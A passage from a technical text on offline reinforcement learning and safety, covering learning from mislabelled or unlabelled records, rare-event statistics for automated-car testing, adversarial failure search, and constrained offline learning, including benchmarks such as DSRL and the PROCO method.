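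Shin, Dragan and Brown had independently noticed that training with zeros or a constant often worked as well as training with the true rewards (*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2023). An early version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), tested four algorithms, three of which Li and colleagues did not use. The algorithms needed no reward information with expert data, but did much worse without it when the data was random or multi-task.

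Shin and colleagues also showed that labels can produce new behaviour when the data are varied enough. Their dataset recorded a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze. People compared short clips and preferred those that fitted an anticlockwise circuit. The system learned from these preferences and the recordings to circle the maze indefinitely, although no recorded episode contained a complete circuit.

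Later work has treated the original finding as a problem with the benchmarks. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new datasets on which a policy cannot succeed merely by staying within the data. Existing methods for learning rewards from preferences failed on many of the new tasks, even with a lot of feedback. A high score on D4RL is therefore weak evidence that a method can use old data to optimize a new objective.

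### Giving unlabelled records a reward of zero

Yu and colleagues deliberately used wrong labels to make use of unlabelled records. Their method gives every unlabelled record the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero, and then trains on all the data. The table shows scores on Hopper with 10,000 labelled records and about a million unlabelled ones.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zeros for the rest | True rewards for the rest |
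|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |

In the first two rows, the false labels did almost no harm and the extra data helped a great deal. Adding medium data to expert data lowered the score, but the true rewards did no better, so the zero labels did not cause the drop. In the last row, the zero labels lowered the score by 29 points, leaving it below the score without the extra data.

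The method also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to learn ten tasks from camera images. Giving the unlabelled records zero reward raised the arm's average success rate from 60.8 to 67.3 percent, while giving them their true rewards raised it to 66.4 percent. Yu and colleagues found that about 60 percent of the unlabelled records were successes, so zero was the wrong label for most of them.

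The method is safest when the labelled records are a random sample of the whole dataset. If 1 percent of the records for every state-action pair have labels, filling in zeros for the rest reduces each pair's average reward to 1 percent of its true value. This multiplies the whole objective by 0.01, so the best policy stays the same.

When the labelled and unlabelled data differ, the false labels introduce a bias, and the method helps only if this bias is smaller than the benefit of the extra data. This is likely if the labelled data are expert and the unlabelled data are mediocre but broad, since low rewards for mediocre behaviour are roughly right. It is also likely if the unlabelled data are much better than the labelled data, because a conservative learner stays close to the good behaviour. The method is also more likely to help on long tasks, because the error from having too few records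 can grow with the square of the horizon, while the bias from false labels grows only in proportion to it.

The method tends to fail when the labelled data are mediocre and the unlabelled data are no better, as in the last row. Yu and colleagues partly fixed this by keeping only the unlabelled records with a high conservative value estimate, which raised the score in that row from 9.9 to 33.2.

A company with a safety cost has to reverse the rule and fill missing labels with the highest possible cost, because that corresponds to the lowest reward. Suppose the courier firm has labelled all 100 trips on one street, and they average two close passes. On a second street it has labelled only 10 of 100 trips, and those average four. Filling the gaps with zeros gives the second street an average of 0.4, which makes it look five times safer than the first. If a trip can have at most five close passes,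 filling the gaps with fives gives the second street an average of 4.9. That puts the streets in the right order, but it would also make a safe street look dangerous if the firm had labelled few of its trips.

### Safe records and safe policies

The hidden constraint also leads to a safety guarantee. Li and colleagues prove that if the data cover only safe states, and some policy can stay within the data, then a sufficiently pessimistic learner will, with high probability, visit only safe states, whatever the reward labels are. For episodes of fixed length, the theorem directly bounds the probability that the learned policy ever leaves the data.

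The people or programs that produced the data need not have acted safely, because a company can delete the unsafe records before training. If a recorded path led to an accident, the edited record ends just before it, and the learner avoids that path for the same reason it avoided the lava. The company can keep its original reward, which now affects only which policy is selected from those that stay within the safe records. Li and colleagues point out that this could avoid the need to collect harmful examples, such as injuries to patients.

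The company still needs safety labels to filter out the unsafe records, even though training does not use them. The remaining data must also support a safe policy. If every delivery in the courier log had a close pass somewhere, and no combination of the remaining pieces made a complete route, the theorem would guarantee nothing. In Li and colleagues' tests of this filtering, some learned policies were unsafe.

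### Data biased against the new objective

Li and colleagues warn that data can also be biased against what the user wants, so even a correct reward may not lead to the right behaviour. They give racial and gender bias as examples and say that relabelling cannot easily correct them.

A log made under an old objective can be favourable for that objective but unfavourable for its replacement. In the earlier road log, cars drove on 9,900 times, slowed 90 times and stopped 10 times. Suppose a learner receives only zero rewards and subtracts a penalty of 1/√n for an action with n records. The resulting estimates are −0.01 for driving on, −0.11 for slowing and −0.32 for stopping, so the learner drives on. As before, this is right if collisions don't affect the objective and badly wrong if each one subtracts 100,000 from it. A company that tested this policy only on speed would not detect the problem.

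If the company knows the collision probabilities from another source, correct labels are enough to fix this choice, because the log contains at least a few examples of stopping.

Labels cannot help if the old objective caused the useful records to end too early. Suppose the courier firm's dispatchers took over any delivery that was running ten minutes late, and the log stopped there. Fast riders completed all twelve junctions and averaged 0.5 close passes per junction. Careful riders averaged 0.1, but dispatchers always took over their deliveries after eight junctions. The firm later labels every close pass correctly and trains a pessimistic learner to minimize them.

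The expected number of close passes is 6 on the fast route and 1.2 on the careful route, but the log covers only the first 0.8 of the careful route's total and leaves out its last four junctions. If the learner assumes five close passes at each of those junctions, it estimates 20.8 for the careful route and chooses the fast one. It would make the same choice if it assumed any number above 1.3 per junction. To correct this, the firm needs records of careful riders at the last four junctions, or other evidence that they would average fewer than 1.3 close passes at each.

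## Rare events with large costs

In the earlier road log examples, the company had another source for the probability of a collision after each action. With only the log, it must estimate those probabilities from 10,000 decisions, almost none of which led to a collision.

### How many records a rare cost needs

Suppose an event has probability p and costs M whenever it happens, so its expected cost is pM. The average cost over n independent records estimates pM with a standard error of

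$$M\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\approx M\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}.$$

Dividing this by pM gives a relative error of 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of events. A relative error of 10 percent therefore requires about 100 events, or 100/p records. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, use a stricter standard. They require that the 95 percent confidence interval extend no more than the chosen percentage either side of the estimate. For 10 percent, that takes about 384 events.

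Two events can have the same expected cost but take very different amounts of data to estimate. An event with a probability of 1 in 100 and a cost of 100 has an expected cost of 1, as does one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a cost of 100,000. Estimating the expected cost to within 10 percent takes about 10,000 records for the first event and about 10 million for the second. The number of records grows in proportion to the cost, M, because the event becomes rarer as its cost rises. If the probability stayed the same and the absolute error were held fixed, the number would grow in proportion to M², as in reward-free exploration.

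When a log contains no events, the estimated cost is zero, but the true cost may not be. If each record has probability p of containing an event, the probability of seeing none in n records is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A log of 10,000 decisions without a collision is therefore consistent with a collision probability of up to 3 in 10,000. If each collision costs 100,000, the expected cost could be as high as 30 per decision. The rule assumes that conditions stay the same.

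### Pessimism and the best-covered action

In the road log, driving on leads to a collision once in 5,000 decisions. The log's 9,900 records of driving on should contain 1.98 collisions on average, with a 14 percent chance of containing none. Suppose the company finds two collisions after driving on and none after slowing or stopping. For each action, it computes the highest collision probability at which a count as low as the one observed would still occur in 5 percent of such logs. The table shows these probabilities multiplied by a collision cost of 100,000.

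| Action | Records | Collisions seen | True expected cost | Estimated cost | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 9,900 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 64 |
| Slow | 90 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3,300 |
| Stop | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26,000 |

The upper bounds rank the actions in the reverse of their true order. A learner that uses this ranking will choose to drive on, the most dangerous action, because the log covers it best. The ordinary rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.5 are too small to change the ranking. As before, driving on at this collision cost loses 19.5 per decision compared with stopping.

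Raising the penalty for collisions doesn't help, because all three bounds grow in proportion to it. The learner drives on at any penalty, and its preference for driving on strengthens as the company gives more weight to safety. Lowering the confidence level doesn't help either. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent for components, and at that level the bounds would be about 27, 770 and 6,700.

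The choice does change if the company uses the common formula for a confidence bound, which adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the average. With no collisions, the estimated standard error is zero, so the bounds are 44 for driving on and zero for the other two actions. The learner then slows, which is better than driving on, but only because the formula rules out any risk of collision on the basis of 90 uneventful records.

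A learner without any pessimism makes the same mistake. It slows when the log contains two collisions, losing 1.6 per decision compared with stopping, and drives on in the 14 percent of logs that contain none. A dangerous action that drivers had rarely tried could also easily mislead it. Suppose the log contained ten swerves onto the pavement, an action that earns a reward of 0.95 and leads to a collision 5 percent of the time. There is a 60 percent chance that none of the ten ended in a collision, in which case the learner would prefer swerving to slowing, at an expected loss of 5,000.

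None of this contradicts the guarantee for pessimistic learners, which bounds the loss by the uncertainty about the best action. The best action here is stopping, and the uncertainty about it is about 26,000. The loss of 19.5 is well within that bound, but the bound is far too loose to be useful.

Correcting the ranking would take many more records. With 100 more collision-free stops, the upper bound for stopping would still be about 2,700. If the rest of the log stayed the same, the company would need about 4,750 stops before the learner ranked stopping above driving on. If the cars kept behaving as before, slowing would typically rank above driving on after about 1.5 million decisions, and stopping would rank above slowing only after more than 100 million.

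### Knowledge from outside the log

The company can correct the choice without new records if it knows that a stopped car does not drive into others. It sets the collision probability for stopping to zero, which removes the bound of 26,000. The only remaining uncertainty about stopping is in its ordinary reward, about 0.32 with ten records, so the learner now stops.

Weaker knowledge may not be enough, because the company has to know at least roughly how much slowing reduces the collision risk. Suppose it knows only that slowing is no more dangerous than driving on. The upper bound of 64 then applies to both actions, and the learner still drives on because doing so earns 0.1 more schedule reward. If the company knows that slowing at least halves the collision risk, the bound for slowing falls to 32 and the learner slows.

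Using near misses to estimate collision risk also requires outside knowledge. If one near miss in 100 becomes a collision, the log should contain about 198 near misses in which the car drove on, enough to estimate their rate to within about 7 percent. Multiplying that rate by 1/100 gives a much more precise collision probability than counting two collisions. However, two collisions are too few to establish the 1 in 100 ratio, or to show that it also holds for cars that slow.

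Adding knowledge differs from adding data because it rules out possibilities that the log leaves open. Ten stops without a collision are almost as likely when the probability of a collision is 1 percent as when it is zero, so the company's assumption settles the question, and the ten records barely test it. If, for example, another car hit the stopped car from behind once in 1,000 stops, stopping would have an expected cost of 100, five times that of driving on, but there would be a 99 percent chance that the ten recorded stops included no such collision. More records of driving on would not reveal the mistake either.

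### Reweighting collisions

A company can try to estimate a new policy's cost by reweighting the old records, as it might for any other objective. If the new policy π takes an action more often than the behaviour policy μ did, each record of that action counts for more. The estimate for a single decision is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i c_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i)}{\mu(a_i)},$$

where a is the recorded action and c is its cost. For a policy that always slows, each of the 90 slowing records has a weight of 111 and every other record has a weight of zero.

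This method is correct on average, but no estimate it gives from a log like the road log is close to the true value. If a collision costs 100,000, the true expected cost of slowing is 2. In 99.8 percent of such logs, no slowing car has a collision and the estimate is zero. In nearly all the others, one slowing car has a collision, that collision counts 111 times, and the estimate is about 1,100.

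Rare collisions already require a lot of data, and weighting the records multiplies that requirement. If W is the average weight of the records in which the new policy would have a collision, a relative error of 10 percent requires about 100W/p records. For slowing, that is 556 million decisions. In longer episodes, the weight is the product of the weights of successive actions. If a collision could happen only after a car had slowed at two junctions in a row, W would be about 12,300, and the company would need about 62 billion episodes at the same collision probability p.

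Analysts often cap large weights to stabilize such estimates. With a cap of 10, a collision after slowing would count 10 times instead of 111, so on average the method would estimate less than a tenth of the true cost. The more a policy relies on actions that are rare in the log, the safer this error makes it look.

### Objectives about the worst outcomes

Some safety objectives concern only the worst outcomes. The most common is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. For a cost C,

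$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\min_{t}\left\{t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb E\bigl[\max(C-t,0)\bigr]\right\}.$$

With α at 1 percent, the objective doesn't depend on differences among the best 99 percent of outcomes, so only about n/100 records directly determine the estimate. In the road log, n/100 is 99 for driving on, less than 1 for slowing and 0.1 for stopping. For slowing and stopping, the estimate is therefore the worst cost recorded, which is probably lower than the true figure if the worst outcomes are too rare to show up in so few records. To have 100 records in the tail, the company would need 10,000 records of each action at α = 1 percent and a million at α = 0.01 percent.

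A tail objective can also change which action the data need to cover. If a collision with cost M is the only source of cost and its probability p is smaller than α, CVaR equals pM/α. Switching from expected cost to the average cost of the worst 1 percent of outcomes is therefore equivalent to multiplying the collision cost by 100. With a collision cost of 1,000, slowing has the lowest expected cost, and the single-policy coefficient C\* is 111. Under the 1 percent objective, stopping is best and C\* is 1,000.

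If α is smaller than p, the objective no longer distinguishes between different collision probabilities. At α = 0.01 percent, driving on has a CVaR equal to the full cost of a collision, because every outcome in the tail is a collision. An action that always caused a collision would have the same CVaR. A company that chooses a very small α to be careful may therefore get an objective that needs more data and is less informative about common dangers.

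### Test miles for automated cars

The same arithmetic became well known through estimates of how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as their benchmark. They made similar calculations for reported injuries and crashes.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
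|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row comes from applying the rule of three to miles. The figure in the last row leaves a 20 percent chance of missing a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Detecting a 5 percent improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

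*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares the RAND figures with two other estimates from the period, Mobileye's 30 billion miles for a 99.9 percent improvement and Volvo's 5 billion for a 50 percent improvement. It points out that all three rely on a normal approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. Kalra and Paddock recommend the approximation only when they expect more than 30 events.

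Automated cars have since driven far enough to settle some of these comparisons. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million of Waymo's miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

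Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a 95 percent reduction. This implies about three such crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Three events are too few for a precise rate, but the 95 percent upper bound on their expected number is about 7.8, which is 87 percent below the human figure if that figure is exact. Very large improvements are much easier to detect than the 20 percent improvement in Kalra and Paddock's table.

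The evidence about deaths is weaker because deaths are rare. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles, and estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 32 times that distance.

These miles also come only from policies that Waymo used. Even if three serious crashes are enough to show that the cars are safer than human drivers, they provide little evidence about which changes would make the cars safer. A log can therefore be adequate for evaluating a policy's safety but inadequate for learning a safer policy.

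### The curse of rarity

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) argues that this difficulty affects every part of automated driving, from recognizing objects to choosing actions. Dangerous situations are rare and can arise from a vast number of combinations of weather, roads and behaviour, so most records contain very little information about any of them. Improving a system makes the problem worse, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous situations to learn from.

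Their mathematical argument concerns how neural networks learn. At each training step, a program computes an adjustment from each record in a batch and averages them to estimate how to change the network. Suppose the records of ordinary driving contribute nothing on average but each adds random noise. If only one record in a million is safety-critical, and all records are about equally noisy, setting the contributions of ordinary records to zero leaves the estimate unchanged on average and reduces its variance at least a millionfold.

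Liu and Feng say that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, which they define as the number of factors of ten in 1/p. Exponential growth with rarity is therefore growth in proportion to 1/p, as in the sample arithmetic. The assumption of equal noise is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random.

An experiment in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) supports the argument. The team trained simulated traffic to cause crashes with an automated car. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, but the same algorithm learned to cause crashes after the team removed the 99.3 percent of steps that a safety metric classed as uncritical.

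Deciding which records to keep is difficult. The earlier version of Liu and Feng's paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), warns that crash records alone may not be enough. A learner also needs near misses, because they contain the actions that prevented a crash. Even a crash record may begin with a long stretch of ordinary driving with no useful information.

Filtering can reduce noise in a fixed log, but it cannot add events. The road log would still have only two collisions, and the relative error in their rate would still be about 70 percent. Giving rare records more weight doesn't add events either. Liu and Feng report that existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of common to rare examples below 1,000 to 1, while safety-critical driving tasks often have ratios above a million to 1.

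They propose gathering or generating more rare events, building models that generalize and reason better, and making dangerous situations less common, for example with roadside sensors. Only better models could make an existing log sufficient without new driving data, by supplying knowledge from elsewhere, such as what a language model has learned about roads from text. The company would then have to trust that knowledge as it trusted its assumption about stopped cars.

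### Searching for failures

A company that can still run tests can search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur naturally. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a four-step method for doing this, developed at DeepMind. The researchers tested it on a simulated racing car that should not hit walls and a simulated humanoid robot that should not fall over.

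1. While training the system, record the starting conditions of each episode and whether it ended in failure.
2. Train a network to predict the probability of failure, f, from the starting conditions and the stage of training.
3. To find a failure, draw many starting conditions at random, test the finished system on the one with the highest f, and repeat until it fails.
4. To estimate how often the system fails, accept each randomly drawn starting condition with probability √f, and divide each failure by √f to correct for the extra difficulty of the tests.

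The first two steps use old data for a new purpose. The finished humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so its log contained too few failures to learn from. Earlier versions fell more often, and their logs showed which starting positions were difficult, so a worse policy's log is more useful for this purpose than an expert's.

Random testing made the robot look safer than it was. It took more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one fall, which was more than the team had used to train the robot. In a comparison of 50 versions of the robot, random testing found no failures in 36 of them even after 500,000 episodes, so it could not rank those 36. The new method selected a version that was more than three times as reliable.

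Feng and colleagues applied the same principle to traffic. Nearby vehicles normally behave as they do in recorded human driving, but at selected moments one makes a dangerous manoeuvre. In a test on a two-lane highway, this raised the crash rate from 1.58 in 10 million to about 3 in 1,000. The method recovers the natural rate by counting each crash as, on average, roughly one twenty-thousandth of a crash. The team also tested a real car on two tracks, where it responded to virtual traffic.

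| Task | Random testing | Searching for failures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, racing car | 1,000 episodes | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate failure rate within a factor of 3, racing car | 11,000 episodes | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate failure rate within a factor of 3, humanoid | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 | 34 times |
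| Estimate crash rate within 30 percent, simulated highway | 190 million tests | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Estimate crash rate within 30 percent, real car on highway track | 25 million tests | 156 | 160,000 times |

The first two rows give medians over five trained systems. Finding one failure is much easier than estimating the failure rate, because the estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion.

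These methods use the same weighting formula that failed on the road log, where a single collision could count 111 times because the old policy seldom took the action that the company wanted to evaluate. Here, the tester deliberately produces more failures than would occur naturally, so each one counts for much less than one. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, explain that the ideal test would sample only failures, in their natural proportions. Every failure would then have a weight equal to the overall failure probability, and a single sample would give the exact answer. Constructing this test requires already knowing that probability, but their approximation, for cars cutting in from another lane, needed about 10,000 times fewer samples than random testing.

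The estimate is right on average only if the tests can produce every kind of failure that occurs naturally. If the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous situation as safe, the tester will seldom try it, and with a limited number of tests the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues also assume that earlier versions of the system fail in similar ways to the finished one. They found that repeating only the situations in which earlier versions had failed was less reliable. For one of the five humanoids, none of those situations caused a fall, although the robot still fell in others.

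Traffic simulations also depend on the driving data they are built from. Feng and colleagues weight each crash by how often the manoeuvre that led to it occurs in normal traffic. If their recordings contain no drivers who reverse on a highway, a model fitted closely to those recordings will give such behaviour almost no weight, however many tests they run. Their tests mainly varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and left weather and several other conditions for later work.

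New data can fill some of these gaps without endangering anyone. Thalapanane, Senthil Kumar and colleagues (2024) note in *TRAVERSE* that people usually collect driving data in safe, normal conditions. They built a virtual-reality simulator that puts human drivers into situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a car running a red light, and records how they brake and steer. In a study with 31 participants, it scored better than an earlier simulator on most ratings of realism. It is harder to establish whether people react to a virtual crash as they would to a real one, because few records of real crashes exist.

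## Adding a safety constraint to an existing log

Companies often write safety goals as limits instead of penalties. A courier firm may want the fastest deliveries that average no more than one close pass per trip, without deciding how many minutes a close pass is worth. Training then has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{c}\le\kappa,$$

where r is the reward, c is the cost and κ is the limit. *Constrained offline learning* means solving this problem from a fixed log.

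With a safety constraint added, the log has to cover the best policy that meets the limit, and that policy changes as the limit tightens. The table shows the effect of a collision limit on the earlier road log, in which cars seldom slowed and almost never stopped. As before, the company knows each action's collision probability from another source.

| Collisions allowed per million decisions | Best policy within the limit | Reward | C\* |
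|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Always drive on | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 100 | Drive on 44%, slow 56% | 0.94 | 62 |
| 20 | Always slow | 0.90 | 111 |
| 10 | Slow 50%, stop 50% | 0.70 | 500 |
| 0 | Always stop | 0.50 | 1,000 |

With a fixed collision cost, C\* jumped whenever the best action changed. Under a limit, the best policy usually mixes two actions, so C\* changes gradually. Still, halving the limit from 200 to 100 makes C\* about 60 times larger while reducing the reward by only 6 percent.

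### Learning how large the penalty should be

Many methods turn the limit back into a penalty, whose size λ they have to learn:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;V^{\pi}_{r}-\lambda\,(V^{\pi}_{c}-\kappa).$$

The learner raises the penalty λ when its current policy exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. In the road example, the right penalty is about 556 for any limit between 20 and 200 collisions per million, and 20,000 for any limit between 0 and 20. These are the collision penalties at which the best action changed earlier. At a penalty of 556, driving on and slowing are equally good, so the learner also has to find the right mix of the two.

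This procedure is hard to run on a fixed log because the learner has to estimate the cost of every policy it tries. If λ overshoots 20,000, the current policy is to stop, and the log has only ten records of stopping. The log may cover the final policy well and still have too little data about other policies for the learner to find it. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) points out that an earlier method of this kind needed close to all-policy coverage for this reason.

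Ko and colleagues' algorithm avoids the difficulty by searching over w(s,a), the ratio of a policy's occupancy of each state-action pair to that pair's frequency in the log. The policy's average cost is then the average of w(s,a)c(s,a) over the log, and capping w excludes policies that the log barely covers. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) uses a related approach for environments whose transitions are linear in known features. Ko and colleagues extend it to general function classes.

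### The guarantee and its assumptions

Ko and colleagues make five main assumptions:

1. The data cover an optimal policy among those that meet the limit, with a coefficient of at most C\*, and the learner knows C\*.
2. Some policy stays below every limit by a margin of at least φ. This is known as Slater's condition.
3. The class of value functions contains the reward value of every candidate policy, as well as certain weighted sums of its reward and constraint values.
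4. The class of ratios contains the optimal policy's ratio.
5. No ratio in the class exceeds C\*, and no value function exceeds (2 + 1/φ)/(1−γ).

Let κ be a limit on the discounted average cost per step, and let the reward be the same kind of average. With high probability, the learned policy's reward is then at most ε below the optimal policy's, and its cost is at most κ + ε, where

$$\varepsilon\approx C^{*}\sqrt{\frac{\log(\text{size of the classes})}{n}}$$

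and n is the number of records.

The policy is therefore guaranteed to meet the limit only approximately. For a limit of 20 collisions per million, an excess of even 10 per million would be serious. With C\* at 111, the formula requires roughly 120 trillion records to keep the excess that small, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Much of that number comes from the generality of the bound, which treats a rare collision like any other cost between 0 and 1.

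The required number of records also grows with the square of C\*, whereas the earlier bounds for a single reward grew in proportion to C\*. Tightening the limit from 200 to 20 collisions per million multiplies the requirement by about 12,000 instead of 110. This is an upper bound for one algorithm, and a better method might need fewer records.

A limit of zero violates the second assumption, because no policy can have a cost below zero. Ko and colleagues suggest loosening the limit slightly to create a margin φ. But if the margin is very small, the value functions in the fifth assumption can become very large, since they can grow in proportion to 1/φ.

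The guarantee is also narrower with a constraint. The unconstrained learner does nearly as well as any policy the log covers, as the earlier pessimistic learners did, but with a constraint this is proved only for the optimal policy within the limit. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing if the log covers a safe, nearly optimal policy but not the optimal one.

### A benchmark with plenty of violations

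Most experiments on constrained offline learning use the DSRL benchmark, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has 38 simulated tasks and more than 75,000 recorded episodes. In some tasks, a robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. In others, it gets more reward for running faster, but exceeding a speed limit counts against the safety constraint. Nine tasks involve driving in traffic.

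Liu and colleagues deliberately collected a wide range of safe and unsafe behaviour. For each task, they trained several expert policies under different cost limits and pooled the episodes. They plotted each episode by total reward and total cost, and removed episodes from crowded parts of the plot. The remaining data show how much reward a robot can get at many levels of cost. Optional filters make the data harder to learn from, for example by deleting episodes with high reward and low cost.

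A company's old log is unlikely to resemble DSRL's data, whose collectors knew the cost function in advance, trained policies to respect it and could allow violations because the robots were simulated. Even simple methods can benefit from such data. On eight DSRL tasks, Ko and colleagues compared their algorithm with one that clones only the episodes within the limit. Cloning had a higher average reward (0.52 against 0.30) and an average cost of 0.82, where 1 is the limit. Their algorithm had an average cost of 0.30 and was the only one to meet the limit on every task. Cloning probably did well because the dataset already contained episodes from experts trained under similar limits.

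### Safe-but-doomed states

A state is *safe-but-doomed* if it contains no violation but makes a later one unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle it cannot steer around. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. When it is 30 metres away, it has not hit anything, but even with full braking it will hit the obstacle two seconds later at 10 metres per second. A log with ten records per second would contain about 20 such records before the crash, all correctly labelled collision-free.

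If a safety driver or a remote operator always intervenes at 30 metres, the log contains doomed states but no crashes. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of people who stop a robot just before it collides.

Several recent methods try to identify doomed states by estimating the worst violation that the best policy would still encounter. Let h(s) be −1 if a state is safe and a positive number if it is not. The methods estimate a value Q for each state and action from

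$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Bigl\{h(s),\;\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Bigr\}.$$

A state is *feasible* if some action has a value of zero or less. Taking the maximum carries a future violation back to earlier states, and taking the minimum accounts for the policy choosing the action that best avoids it.

Discounting limits how early the warning appears. A state t steps before an unavoidable violation has value −1 + γᵗ(h⁺ + 1), where h⁺ is the score of an unsafe state. With γ = 0.99, the value is positive only within the last 68 steps before the violation if h⁺ = 1, and within the last 324 if h⁺ = 25.

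*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoids discounting by working in rounds. It starts with all states that have no violation, and each round removes those from which no action leads to a state still in the set. After k rounds, the set contains only states from which a policy can stay safe for k more steps. The car at 30 metres would drop out at about the twentieth round.

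Both approaches depend on violations in the data. If every recorded state is safe, h is −1 everywhere, and the recursion above gives −1 for every state and action. Wang and Zhang's method likewise has no basis for removing anything. A learner that uses either estimate will treat the whole log as safe and optimize the reward.

### Training after the violations are gone

Xue and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on 17 DSRL tasks by removing all unsafe data from the training sets and then training six existing methods. They divided each episode's total cost by 10 and counted a policy as safe if its average score was at most 1. Since their formulation gives each unsafe state a cost of 1, a "safe" policy could average up to ten unsafe steps per episode.

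None of the six methods was safe on more than three tasks. Behavioural cloning was safe on none, with an average cost of 4.44. CCAC, a conservative algorithm, was safe on three, but its reward was zero or less on all of them, so its robots achieved nothing useful there.

The team then added its own system, PROCO, to three of the methods. PROCO replaces the missing violations with simulated ones:

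1. Train several neural networks on the log to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Give a language model a written description of the safety rule and of the robot's sensor readings, and ask it to write a cost function in code. The instructions tell it to count states close to a violation as unsafe too.
3. Check the code against 100 unsafe samples, all of which it should flag, and against the safe data, of which it should flag between 10 and 30 percent. If it fails, report the result to the language model and ask for a new version, up to ten times.
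4. Starting from recorded states, simulate slightly varied actions and keep the results that the cost function flags.
5. Estimate feasibility from the relabelled log and the simulated violations together, but train the policy itself only on the log.

The table shows the results. A reward of 0 corresponds to the worst episode in the dataset and 1 to the best.

| Method | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Mean cost, alone | Mean cost, with PROCO | Mean reward, alone | Mean reward, with PROCO |
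|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

FISOR estimates feasibility with the recursion described above. When its data contained no violations, it had one of the highest safety costs. Adding PROCO reduced that cost by 94 percent but also reduced the reward by 72 percent. On six tasks, the combined system earned a reward of 0.03 or less, so part of the reduction in cost came from robots that did very little.

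The experiment used some unsafe data, since Xue and colleagues kept 100 unsafe samples per task to check the cost function. These samples mattered, although the test that showed this also removed the check against safe data. Without either check, FISOR with PROCO had a mean cost of 1.45 and was safe on 8 tasks instead of 15.

Much of the gain came from the cost function alone. Using it to relabel the log, without simulating any violations, gave a mean cost of 1.27, compared with 10.70 for FISOR by itself. Adding simulated violations reduced the mean cost to 0.60 and raised the number of safe tasks from 7 to 15. Relabelling can evidently make a violation-free log much more useful if the new labels indicate which safe states are dangerously close to unsafe ones.

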